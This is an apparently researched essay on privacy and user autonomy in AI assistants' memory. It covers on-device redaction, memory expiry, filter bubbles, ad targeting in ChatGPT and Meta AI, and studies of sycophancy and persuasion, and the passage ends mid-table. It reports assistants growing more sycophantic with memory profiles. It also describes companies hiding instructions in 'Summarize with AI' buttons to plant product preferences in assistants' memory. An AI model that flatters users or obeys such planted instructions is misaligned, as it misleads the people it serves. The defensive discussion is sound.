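Mireshghallah and colleagues provide good evidence that removing unneeded details from an assistant's memory can protect privacy without making its messages less useful. For five of their invented people, they kept the number of necessary details in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added details that didn't belong in the message. Privacy violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same.

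The researchers knew which details each message needed, but an assistant has to decide what to store before it knows what the user will ask. Refusing to store the man's hypertension would keep it from his financial adviser, who has no use for it, but also from his doctor, who needs to know about it.

A shop can decide more easily what to store, because it knows what it sells. It can store a customer's shirt size and favourite club and ignore anything she says about her illness. For a general assistant, a reasonable compromise is to store everyday preferences automatically and ask before storing health, money or family matters. Users then have to answer an occasional question, and the assistant won't remember the details they decline to have stored.

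### Separating memories by purpose

A developer can also keep the details but sort them by purpose, so that notes on health don't affect advice about work. In tests designed to provoke this problem, models often let irrelevant notes affect their answers. Pulipaka and colleagues found it most often when the question was about health and the irrelevant notes were about the user's education. By a conservative estimate, models misused the notes in 61% of those cases.

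Sorting the assistant's notes about a user under headings reduces irrelevant use of them with the least loss of helpful use. When Hannoon and colleagues let the sorting model add its own headings, irrelevant use fell by 8.8 points and failures to use helpful notes fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. With eleven fixed headings, irrelevant use fell by only 5.7 points and those failures rose slightly, to 24.4%.

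Letting the model add headings therefore offers protection with almost no drawback. Filtering by similarity again had a much larger drawback, raising the rate of failure to use helpful notes to 71.3%.

Headings offer weak protection, though. The model still reads every note, so a heading is only a hint about which ones to ignore. Nearly half of the cases still went wrong. Each case also had at most 16 notes, far fewer than a long-standing user might have.

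A stricter design would store health notes separately and prevent the shopping part of the assistant from reading them. Then no wording of a request for a shirt could bring up the user's illness. But some facts matter for both health and shopping. If the woman orders a birthday cake, the assistant needs to know about her nut allergy, which it has filed under health. The developer could have the instruction "no nuts" copied into the shopping notes, while the diagnosis and the doctor's name stay in the health notes.

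### Replacing sensitive details before they leave the device

Most assistants run on a company's servers, so the company receives whatever the user types. In *MemPrivacy*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose removing the sensitive parts before the text reaches the company. Many of these researchers work for MemTensor, which develops memory software, or for the phone maker Honor.

Their method has three steps:

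1. A small model on the user's phone finds the private details in a message and replaces each with a label that gives its type. An e-mail address becomes EMAIL_1, for example, and the phone keeps a list of which label stands for what.
2. The company's server processes the message and stores memories that contain only the labels.
3. When the reply comes back, the phone puts the original details in again, so the user reads a normal answer.

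The user can choose how much the phone replaces. The researchers sort details into four levels. The lowest covers ordinary tastes and habits, which the phone never replaces. The second covers details that identify someone, such as a name or address. The third covers sensitive details, such as medical and financial records, and the highest covers passwords and other codes that a thief could use at once.

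To measure the loss of usefulness, the researchers replaced everything above the lowest level and tested three memory systems with questions about earlier conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Labels that give the type | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |
| Labels without a type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
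| Details blanked out permanently | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |

Replacing personal details with typed labels such as EMAIL_1 lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, and by at most 1.6 points on a second set of questions. Blanking the details out lowered scores by 17 to 42 points. The difference makes sense because a server can still use EMAIL_1 as the address for a receipt, whereas a row of asterisks could stand for anything. Replacing only passwords and similar codes had almost no effect on scores.

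This protects the user if someone breaks into the server or an employee reads the stored memories, but any private details that the phone's model misses go to the company in plain text. The largest version of the model scored 87% for recall on conversations packed with private details and 95% on more ordinary ones. These scores give partial credit for details found but labelled imperfectly, so they don't show exactly how many details the model missed. Chen and colleagues trained the model on conversations much like those in the first test, and it may do less well on real ones.

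The choice of detection model matters a great deal. When GPT-5.2 did the detecting instead of the specialised model, the share of correct answers with Mem0 fell from 68.6% to 32.2%. On a data-centre processor, the specialised model took less than half a second per message in ordinary conversations. A phone would probably be slower.

Better detection would not fix two problems with the method. The phone sends ordinary preferences unchanged, so the server could still draw an inference from a larger size, no more wine and an upset stomach. The labels also can't stop the assistant from revealing private information to the wrong person. If the server drafts a message to a landlord that includes a label for the user's illness, the phone will replace the label with the illness. A user would also need a check on outgoing messages.

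### Running the whole assistant on the device

A phone could also run the entire assistant and store its notes locally. The company would then have no copy that could leak, and trackers and advertisers could get nothing from its servers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* recommends this for health questions, either on its own or with a larger model on a server handling everything else.

A phone can run only a fairly small model. Among the models that Mireshghallah and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B is the closest to that size. It included fewer of the necessary details than GPT-5 (46.6% against 56.6%) and had more than twice the violation score (56.9% against 25.1%). Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better on both measures until the gains levelled off. So running the assistant on a phone could protect the user from the company but make the assistant more likely to tell her landlord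 too much.

That comparison uses old models, and the gap may be narrower now. The Qwen3-4B model in *It Takes Two* is smaller than Mistral 7B, and training brought its violation score below 5%. A small model with such training might be better at selecting what to disclose than a large one without it, although it would still contain less information about medicine or underwater photography.

Some information has to leave the phone. To order a shirt, the assistant must tell the shop which size the woman wants. But it can send "medium" without the conversation in which she mentioned it, so the shop learns no more than it would from an order form.

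### Expiry dates

A note with an expiry date disappears unless the user confirms it or the assistant finds that it still applies. Expiry dates suit temporary facts, such as a passing cough, and limit how many notes can combine to reveal something sensitive. If an assistant saves ten notes a month and deletes none, it holds 600 after five years. If each note expires after a year, it never holds more than about 120.

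Expiry dates can make the assistant forget things that are still true, so the developer should set them by the type of information. The assistant might delete a note about a cough after a month and a child's shoe size after six months. It should keep a note about an allergy until the user removes it, perhaps asking once a year whether it is still right.

The experiment in which extra details raised GPT-5's violations without improving its messages suggests that letting notes expire could have little effect on the quality of answers, but only if old notes are mostly unneeded. A developer could check this with volunteers by recording when each note last improved an answer. If 95% of notes about travel plans are never useful again after three months, deleting them then would barely affect answers. Notes about diet, however, might stay useful for years.

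As with deletion, the expiry date also has to apply to the conversation behind the note, or background synthesis could restore it.

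## Testing whether the user's choices remain their own

An assistant can keep a user's details private and still use them to steer her choices. If it shows the woman only her club's shirts because of one old order, it may be creating a preference rather than helping her act on one she already had. The shop's records would look the same in both cases.

### Hidden influence and the case for selection

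*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what affected her. Persuasion gives her reasons she can weigh, and coercion openly limits her options, so neither is manipulation in this sense.

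In one of their examples, a doctor advertises on a health website, where visitors are already looking for that kind of help. This is unlikely to be manipulative. But it is manipulative for a psychiatrist to show the advertisement only to people suspected of depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

Susser and colleagues consider a person autonomous if she can think her choices through and would, on reflection, endorse her reasons as her own. She doesn't have to reflect on every purchase. Manipulation harms her even when it leaves her better off, because it interferes with how she decides. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving someone's life, can outweigh this harm.

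The obvious reply is that all advice involves selecting some options over others. If an assistant can list only five of a shop's 400 football shirts, it has to leave out 395, and even alphabetical order would favour some clubs. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better decisions, make the same point about anyone who designs other people's choices.

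A well-informed assistant can also widen the user's choice. If it has learned that ordinary shirts are tight on the woman's shoulders, it can show her a looser cut that she didn't know existed, whereas a list of five bestsellers might contain nothing that fits her.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants an assistant with no influence at all, but Susser and colleagues object to influence that is hidden and exploits a weakness. Silently filtering for medium probably isn't manipulation by their definition, since nobody is trying to get around the woman's judgement. It could still settle her choice without her noticing, so she can lose some autonomy even if nobody manipulates her.

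Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people question social expectations and act only on goals they fully endorse. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends to train for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons and stands by them, yet the app seems to have taken over her life. If she is both manipulated and autonomous, evidence of manipulation doesn't prove a loss of autonomy, and researchers have to test for that loss separately.

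A builder can therefore measure how the stored profile affects people's choices without determining intent. The profile might narrow the options they see, make the assistant agree with them too readily, or make its arguments more persuasive.

### How a filter confirms its own guess

Suppose the shop's assistant is trying to work out whether the woman prefers her club's shirts or likes the national team's just as much. Assume that if she prefers the club's, she is three times as likely to pick any given club shirt as any given national one. Each season the assistant shows her ten shirts and she buys one.

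| Shirts shown | Chance of a club purchase if she prefers the club | Chance if she likes both equally | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 club, 5 national | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 9 club, 1 national | 96.4% | 90% | 1.07 |
| 10 club | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The ratio measures how strongly a club purchase supports the guess that she prefers the club. If the assistant starts with even odds and she buys five club shirts in a row from balanced lists, the odds rise to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, a probability of 88%. After five purchases from lists with nine club shirts, the probability should be only 59%. After five purchases from lists with only club shirts, it should still be 50%, because she had no way to show a different preference.

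An assistant that counts purchases without accounting for what it displayed will be 88% sure in all three cases. It may then stop showing her any national shirts, and her purchases could never correct its estimate. She may also come to think of herself as someone who only wears club shirts, in which case the assistant will have changed her taste as well as misjudged it.

The software can avoid this by storing the list it showed with each purchase, and by reserving a few places in every list for shirts selected without using her history. She has to scroll a little more, but she gets a chance to choose something her history wouldn't have predicted.

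Conversation makes it harder for users to notice that their options have been narrowed. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out that a chatbot merges its sources into a single account, and that users can't inspect what it left out as easily as they can inspect the order of a results page. A shopper who is recommended a single shirt can't tell what the assistant rejected, whereas she could scroll past the first few results of a search. Dash and colleagues warn of a "conversational filter bubble". They found that ChatGPT saved most memories without a detected request, so users seldom chose the filter themselves.

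Outsiders sometimes try to choose the preferences an assistant acts on. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told a user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers counted more than fifty such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. If one worked, the assistant would treat the company's preference as the user's own.

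There is little direct evidence of how much memory narrows what assistants offer. When CJR looked at news in April 2026, it found no study that had directly tested how personalisation affects the stories and sources people see, and no measurement appears to have been published for shopping assistants either. Hu and colleagues found that memory made models return to the same interests across different questions, but their test used artificial users and didn't follow anyone's choices over time. Self-confirming filters are therefore a plausible risk in assistants, and a shop could easily measure this risk from its own records.

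### Memory and agreement

There is better evidence that a profile can make an assistant too agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for their usual requests for two weeks. The students made an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then compared the answers several models gave with and without these conversations as context.

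One test used ten disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong. In all ten, readers had blamed the person who posted. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile that software had extracted from those conversations.

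| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper gives the changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, because the researchers scored each answer as 0 or 1. Gemini's rate therefore rose from 30% to roughly 75%.

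The students' personal details may not have caused all of the rise in sycophancy. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise, which the raw conversations lacked, so the instruction may have made the models more agreeable. Unrelated artificial conversations also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In the two models the researchers checked, a better understanding of the student's personality made no significant difference to sycophancy.

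Jain and colleagues built their own memory software because companies don't let outside programs use their assistants' memory features. Commercial memory may behave differently, and all five models are over a year old. Still, GPT 5.1's result shows that a model can use a profile without agreeing more. Pulipaka and colleagues found near-total failure in most models, but they used deliberately difficult cases, so Jain and colleagues' figures are probably a better guide to ordinary advice.

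In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each suggested a government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's conversations and once without. The students then rated how close each answer came to their own views on a four-point scale, without knowing which answers had drawn on their conversations.

On average, conversations alone did not significantly change how closely a model's answers matched a student's political views. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its answers moved a quarter to half a point closer to her views than when it had inferred nothing. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude did so for 45%. The students had mostly asked for help with things like coursework and recipes, so probably few of them expected a chatbot to infer their politics.

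The students gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs. Memory may explain only some of these differences in the political answers, because a model's answers also vary when nothing about the user changes. The students didn't compare pairs in which both answers were written without context, so it is unclear how much of the 48% was due to chance.

### Why users' ratings can't settle the matter

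The main evidence of how such agreement affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people.

In the most realistic of these experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds of chat. The model sided with half of them. Those people were afterwards more convinced than the others that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

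Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict. After critical replies, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after agreeable ones. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This is also a form of narrowing, because users heard less about a reason to choose differently, even though they kept all their options.

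Even so, participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the same model again. A company that compares two versions of its assistant by user satisfaction could therefore choose the one that harms people's judgement more.

Knowing that the advice came from a machine didn't protect people either. In another of the experiments, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the source less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

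These experiments compared agreement with disagreement and had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The models also did not use stored memories. Jain and colleagues show that a profile can make some models more agreeable, and Cheng and colleagues show that agreeable models affect people. An experiment would have to test both steps together to show that memory makes users less willing to apologise.

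### Persuasion using personal details

An assistant might also use a profile to work out which argument will persuade a particular person. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated political and social questions for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

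People who debated GPT-4 when it had six facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human without those facts. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The same facts gave human opponents no measurable advantage.

The 81.2% combines the effect of the six facts with that of replacing a human with GPT-4, though many people took it as the effect of personalisation alone. Personalisation's effect is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, fixed a calculation error. The informed version's odds were 48.7% higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs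 from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so the facts may have helped a great deal or not at all.

A much larger experiment found that personalisation had a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The experiment tested three kinds of personalisation. One gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. The other two used such information, plus nine demographic and political details, to train the model or to select its replies.

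Together, these methods moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any of the studies added more than one point. A typical conversation moved opinions by about 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect.

Differences in design explain most of the apparent conflict between the two experiments. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares a model with a human, while Hackenburg and colleagues compare a personalised model with an ordinary one. The first experiment had about 150 people in each of its two GPT-4 groups, too few to measure a small difference. Its participants also argued an assigned side in a timed debate, whereas those in the second chatted freely. The two results are compatible because the corrected interval includes effects close to zero. The larger experiment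 gives a much more precise estimate for political opinions.

Other trials have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored political messages persuaded people no better than its generic ones, though they cautioned in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that stronger models or other methods might do better. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in only one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so a charity or shop with an inaccurate profile of someone might do better to ignore the profile.

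Influencing what people buy may differ from changing their politics. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles. These messages influenced people more than unmatched ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. This is closer than political persuasion to what a shopping assistant could do, and a company that earns money from advertising might pursue even a small gain.

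There is also little research on persuasion that draws on detailed personal knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalisation. Most of the trials above gave the model a few demographic facts or one survey answer. An assistant with two years of conversations might know that someone is lonely, in debt or anxious about their weight, the kinds of weakness Susser and colleagues worry about. The small political effect is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant could do with that knowledge.

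Builders should also watch for persuasion that doesn't depend on the profile. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, telling models to use plenty of facts and evidence made them 2.29 points more persuasive than only telling them to be persuasive. The instruction also made the strongest models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An assistant could persuade the woman to buy an expensive shirt by making many dubious claims about its fabric, without using her profile.

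### The same request with and without the profile

A builder or auditor can find out what a profile does by making the same request with and without it. For the football shirt, the tester could ask "Show me some football shirts for this summer" on the same day, with the same products in stock. The tester might collect ten answers in each of four batches:

- Two batches have no profile. Any difference between them shows how much the answers vary by chance.
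- One batch contains unrelated text as long as the profile. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that extra text can change a model's behaviour even when it contains nothing about the user.
- The last batch contains the woman's real profile.

The results might look like these invented numbers. A shirt is suitable if the shop has it in her size and it costs no more than the limit she set.

| | No profile, first batch | No profile, second batch | Unrelated text | Her profile |
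|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different suitable shirts | 15 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Different teams | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Median price | £60 | £61 | £60 | £72 |
| False claims about products | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The profile seems to reduce the range and raise the price, since the other three batches barely differ on either. It probably didn't cause the extra false claims, because the unrelated text produced as many, although differences in counts this small could easily be due to chance. A real test should cover many users and requests.

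The tester should count only suitable shirts, because otherwise a filter that removes shirts in the wrong size would look like a loss of choice. The tester should also count the shirts that the profile adds. If seven of the nine shirts had appeared in the first batch, the profile removed eight of that batch's 15 suitable shirts, or 53%, and added two. The user may consider that a good exchange if the two new shirts have the looser cut she needs.

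The median price could be higher for an innocent reason, such as her club charging more than others. The tester can check whether the same shirt costs the same in every batch and whether the cheapest suitable shirt has disappeared. To test for sycophancy, the tester can add a mistaken belief to a test profile, such as that more expensive shirts always last longer, and then ask a durability question with a known answer.

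Outside auditors usually can't edit the profile directly, but they can set up test accounts or use controls such as Gemini's "Try without personalization" option.

### Asking users whether they endorse the difference

The measurements show that the profile changes the answer, but only the woman can say whether she wants that. The tester first shows her both lists, unlabelled and in random order, and asks which she would rather use. Then the tester explains each difference separately: "Your profile limited this list to medium. It also left out the national team and the cheapest suitable shirt. Which of these do you want next time?"

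Asking about each effect separately matters because a shopper may welcome one and reject another. She might want to keep the size filter, object to losing the cheapest shirt, and say she had no idea the shop sold national shirts. If she is asked only whether she likes her personalised list, she could easily say yes, and her answer would be taken as approval of all three effects.

This comes close to Susser and colleagues' standard, because it tests whether she accepts the influence once she knows about it, but it can't prove that her choice is her own. Klenk and Hancock point out that we can always ask how someone came to endorse an action, then how she came to accept her reasons for endorsing it, and so on without end. If a year of club-only lists has made the woman fond of club shirts, she may sincerely approve of the filter that gave her that taste. Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise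 preferred the replies that impaired their judgement. Approval therefore shouldn't excuse false claims, and the tester should check accuracy whatever users prefer.

A longer experiment can partly address this problem. The shop could randomly assign new customers to filtered or unfiltered lists for six months, then show everyone the same full range. If the customers who had filtered lists then choose from fewer teams than the others, the filter has probably shaped their taste or habits, even if they all say they are happy with it.

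Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind show why a comparison group is necessary. For five days, 992 people talked to a model about relationships. Each person's model had either a memory of their earlier conversations, a summary of their survey answers, or no information about them. People's views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because they kept using it, not because it was personalised. With the memory group alone, the researchers could have attributed those changes to memory. The groups also differed somewhat in how they sought advice and shared information.

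Five days is too short to detect a slow change in taste. The researchers also designed the trial to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. A shop with millions of customers could detect much smaller effects and follow people for longer.

The builder should decide before the test how to act on each possible result. If 200 users answer, the estimated share who endorse a difference will have a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points. If nearly everyone accepts a filter, it can stay on by default with a visible way to remove it. If opinion is divided, the assistant should ask each user. If most people reject the filter, the builder should remove it even if it increases sales. The woman's own answers can take effect at once. The assistant records medium as her confirmed size and stops treating last August's order as a reason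 to hide every other team.

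## Limiting other uses: advertising, pricing, training and the law

The woman confirms that she wears a medium so that she can get a shirt that fits. The company that stores her answer could also use it to choose advertisements, set a price or train its next model. These are secondary uses, because they go beyond the help she wanted when she gave the information.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below answers on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, but not for Plus, Pro or business subscribers. OpenAI also doesn't show ads in temporary chats or near conversations about health or politics.

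OpenAI can use the current chat and the user's general location and language to choose any ad. If personalised ads are on, it can also use her past chats, her ChatGPT memories and her reactions to earlier ads. She can switch off personalisation, or only the use of past chats and memory, but she will still see ads that match the current conversation. A Free user can remove ads without paying, but she then gets fewer messages and loses some tools, such as image generation.

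OpenAI says that advertisers get only totals, such as views and clicks. It also says that ads run on separate systems and never influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, ChatGPT recommends the same shirt whether or not a shop has paid to advertise. Outsiders can't inspect those systems, but they could send the same requests from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers.

### Whether European ads use past chats

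In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). Two reports published on 31 August differed on whether those ads would use earlier chats. Cornelißen (*ChatGPT-Werbung*, 2026) reported that earlier chats count towards personalised ads. Pogorelec (*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026) wrote that the ads depend on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories.

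OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), in the version of 24 August, resolves the disagreement, because it has separate rules for two kinds of ads.

| | Personalised ads | Generic ads |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may use | Past chats, the current chat, account details, reactions to ads, information from advertisers | The current chat, location, time of day, type of device |
| Legal basis | The user's consent | OpenAI's "legitimate interests" |

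Cornelißen describes what the policy allows once a user consents, while Pogorelec describes the ads people were getting, because according to OpenAI's help page personalised ads are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Any ad a French user saw in autumn 2026 should therefore have been generic. The policy also covers the United Kingdom, which the help page doesn't list as an exception, so a British user who consents might get ads based on old chats.

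Even a generic ad could reflect an old preference. If ChatGPT remembers the woman's size and answers "Here's the home shirt in medium", the size becomes part of the current chat. Outside Europe, OpenAI lists such personalised replies as a signal only for personalised ads. The European policy mentions only the "context of the current chat", which could include the reply. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising that generic ads depend only on what the user typed.

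### Customer lists and visits to other sites

Advertisers can also use their own customer data to target ads in ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two ads to find out how the targeting works. The site could describe the conversations in which it wanted the ads to appear, and could also upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI matches such a list against its users' accounts and lets the advertiser target the people it finds.

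An advertiser can't use a list to single out one person. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target a list, though advertisers can use a shorter list to exclude people. Dellinger (2026) notes in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* that OpenAI doesn't reveal which accounts matched.

The advertiser can also adjust its maximum bid for people on a list, from a tenth of the normal amount to ten times that amount. Suppose a football shop normally bids up to $1 to show an ad and sets a multiplier of five for last season's customers. It would then bid up to $5 to show the woman an ad when she asks ChatGPT about shirts. The shop would be bidding more because of her old order, though she may never have told ChatGPT that she shops there.

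OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, require advertisers to use their own customer data, not lists bought from data brokers. They also forbid lists that contain or relate to sensitive information, such as health or financial distress. Advertisers have to vouch for their own compliance, and a list of e-mail addresses doesn't show how they were chosen. For example, a shop could upload the addresses of everyone who bought maternity clothes without including the word "maternity".

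OpenAI deletes the uploaded file, usually within 24 hours. But the terms let it use audience data for the "development, provision, and improvement" of its products, which is much broader than matching a list. OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, the accompanying data agreement, treats Europe and US states with comprehensive privacy laws as restricted jurisdictions, so the permission may be narrower there.

OpenAI can also receive information about people while they browse other websites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced a cookie that OpenAI ties to a user's ChatGPT account. When she visits an advertiser's site with OpenAI's code installed, her browser sends OpenAI the cookie and details of the page, such as a product she searched for. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and found 936 advertisers' tracking codes across 1,029 web addresses. The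 cookie's setup message included a field for the user's consent decision, so it may not work for people who refuse. The test shows that OpenAI can connect shopping elsewhere to an account, but not what it does with the information.

PPC Land reports that from August 2026 the advertisers' code also sent OpenAI hashed versions of details that people enter in forms, unless the advertiser changed the setting. Hashing turns an e-mail address into a fixed string of characters. This hides the address from a casual reader, but OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses in the same way and look for a match.

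All this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance to users that ads rely on "information that stays within ChatGPT". It's also unclear whether turning off personalisation stops the use of advertisers' lists. OpenAI promises that other chats, ad history and topics will then no longer inform a user's ads, but it doesn't mention the lists. It tells advertisers to avoid lists in the EEA while personalised ads are unavailable there, which suggests that it considers lists a form of personalisation. Turning off personalisation ought therefore to stop their use everywhere.

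### Meta, Amazon, Google and Claude

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, a change it announced that October (Meta, 2025). In its example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for ads.

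Clothing size is not among the excluded subjects, and a question about shirts doesn't look like a conversation about health, so the exclusion may not apply. If the woman asks Meta AI where to find roomier shirts, she might see ads for them, which could be helpful, or for diets, which she might find insulting.

The Star's *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025) reported that the change initially excluded the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. Users elsewhere could not opt out, according to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*, although Meta lets them adjust which ads they see. The new policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). The woman could therefore add to Meta's information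 about her sister by asking Meta AI what to buy her for her birthday.

In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also use people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to personalise its assistant's answers, starting in the United States and several other countries (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Users can switch off this personalisation, but Meta still collects the data.

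Amazon sells both goods and advertising, and knowing a user's preferences can help it sell either. The best evidence about Alexa predates its use of a large language model. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Umar Iqbal and colleagues (2023) gave simulated users different interests, had them talk to Echo speakers and recorded the ads they received. Amazon inferred interests from the conversations and used them to target ads, and other advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for some of these users. Alexa now shares a profile with Amazon's shop, so an advertiser has at least as much to learn from.

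Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* reports that Google has shown ads with its AI-written search summaries since October 2024. In October 2026, Google clarified that it could use data from connected accounts to personalise ads. Someone who links her inbox so that Google can find her hotel booking may then see ads based on her emailed receipts. A separate switch for advertising would let her accept the first use and refuse the second.

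Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point. In February 2026 it ran a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads* (2026). A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to study what its users might buy. It can still use their chats in other ways, and people who can't afford a subscription depend on how much the free version offers. OpenAI's argument that ads pay for wider access is a reasonable case for showing ads, but it doesn't justify basing them on years of conversations.

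### Chat titles that reach trackers

A chatbot can pass on personal information without showing any ads. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, examined nine chatbots and found that six shared chat titles or links with trackers, which are outside companies whose code follows people across websites.

Conversation titles can be revealing because assistants usually write them as summaries. "Looser football shirt for pregnancy" would reveal more to a tracker than the woman's size does. A link to the conversation reveals less if only she can open it, but can expose the whole conversation if she has made it public. Deleting a memory doesn't remove a title that a tracker has already collected.

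The developer can easily prevent this leak by keeping titles out of page addresses and page names, and by removing advertising code from every page that shows a conversation. A shop can still count its visitors without telling another company what they discussed.

### Recommendations planted in memory

Some companies have tried to influence assistants without buying ads, by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons like those Microsoft found in February 2026. The button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, so someone who expects only a summary may not notice the extra instruction.

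If an attempt succeeded, the assistant could still be recommending the company's shirts months later, with no advertising label and no ad setting to turn the recommendations off. Microsoft's researchers counted the attempts they found but did not measure how many worked.

Developers can defend against this by tracking where an instruction came from. If text arrives through a link or a web page, the assistant should ask the user before saving anything from it and name the source, for example "This link contains an instruction to prefer one shop in future. Save it?" Few people would agree to save it. Users can also check their saved memories for companies they don't remember mentioning.

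### How a known preference could raise a price

A shop that sets one price has to consider all its customers. If it knows how much a particular customer wants something, it may earn more by charging her a different price. In the following invented example, each shirt costs the shop £40.

| | Chance of a sale at £60 | Expected profit at £60 | Chance of a sale at £75 | Expected profit at £75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
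| Typical visitor | 50% | £10.00 | 25% | £8.75 |
| Fan who needs the shirt by Saturday | 90% | £18.00 | 80% | £28.00 |

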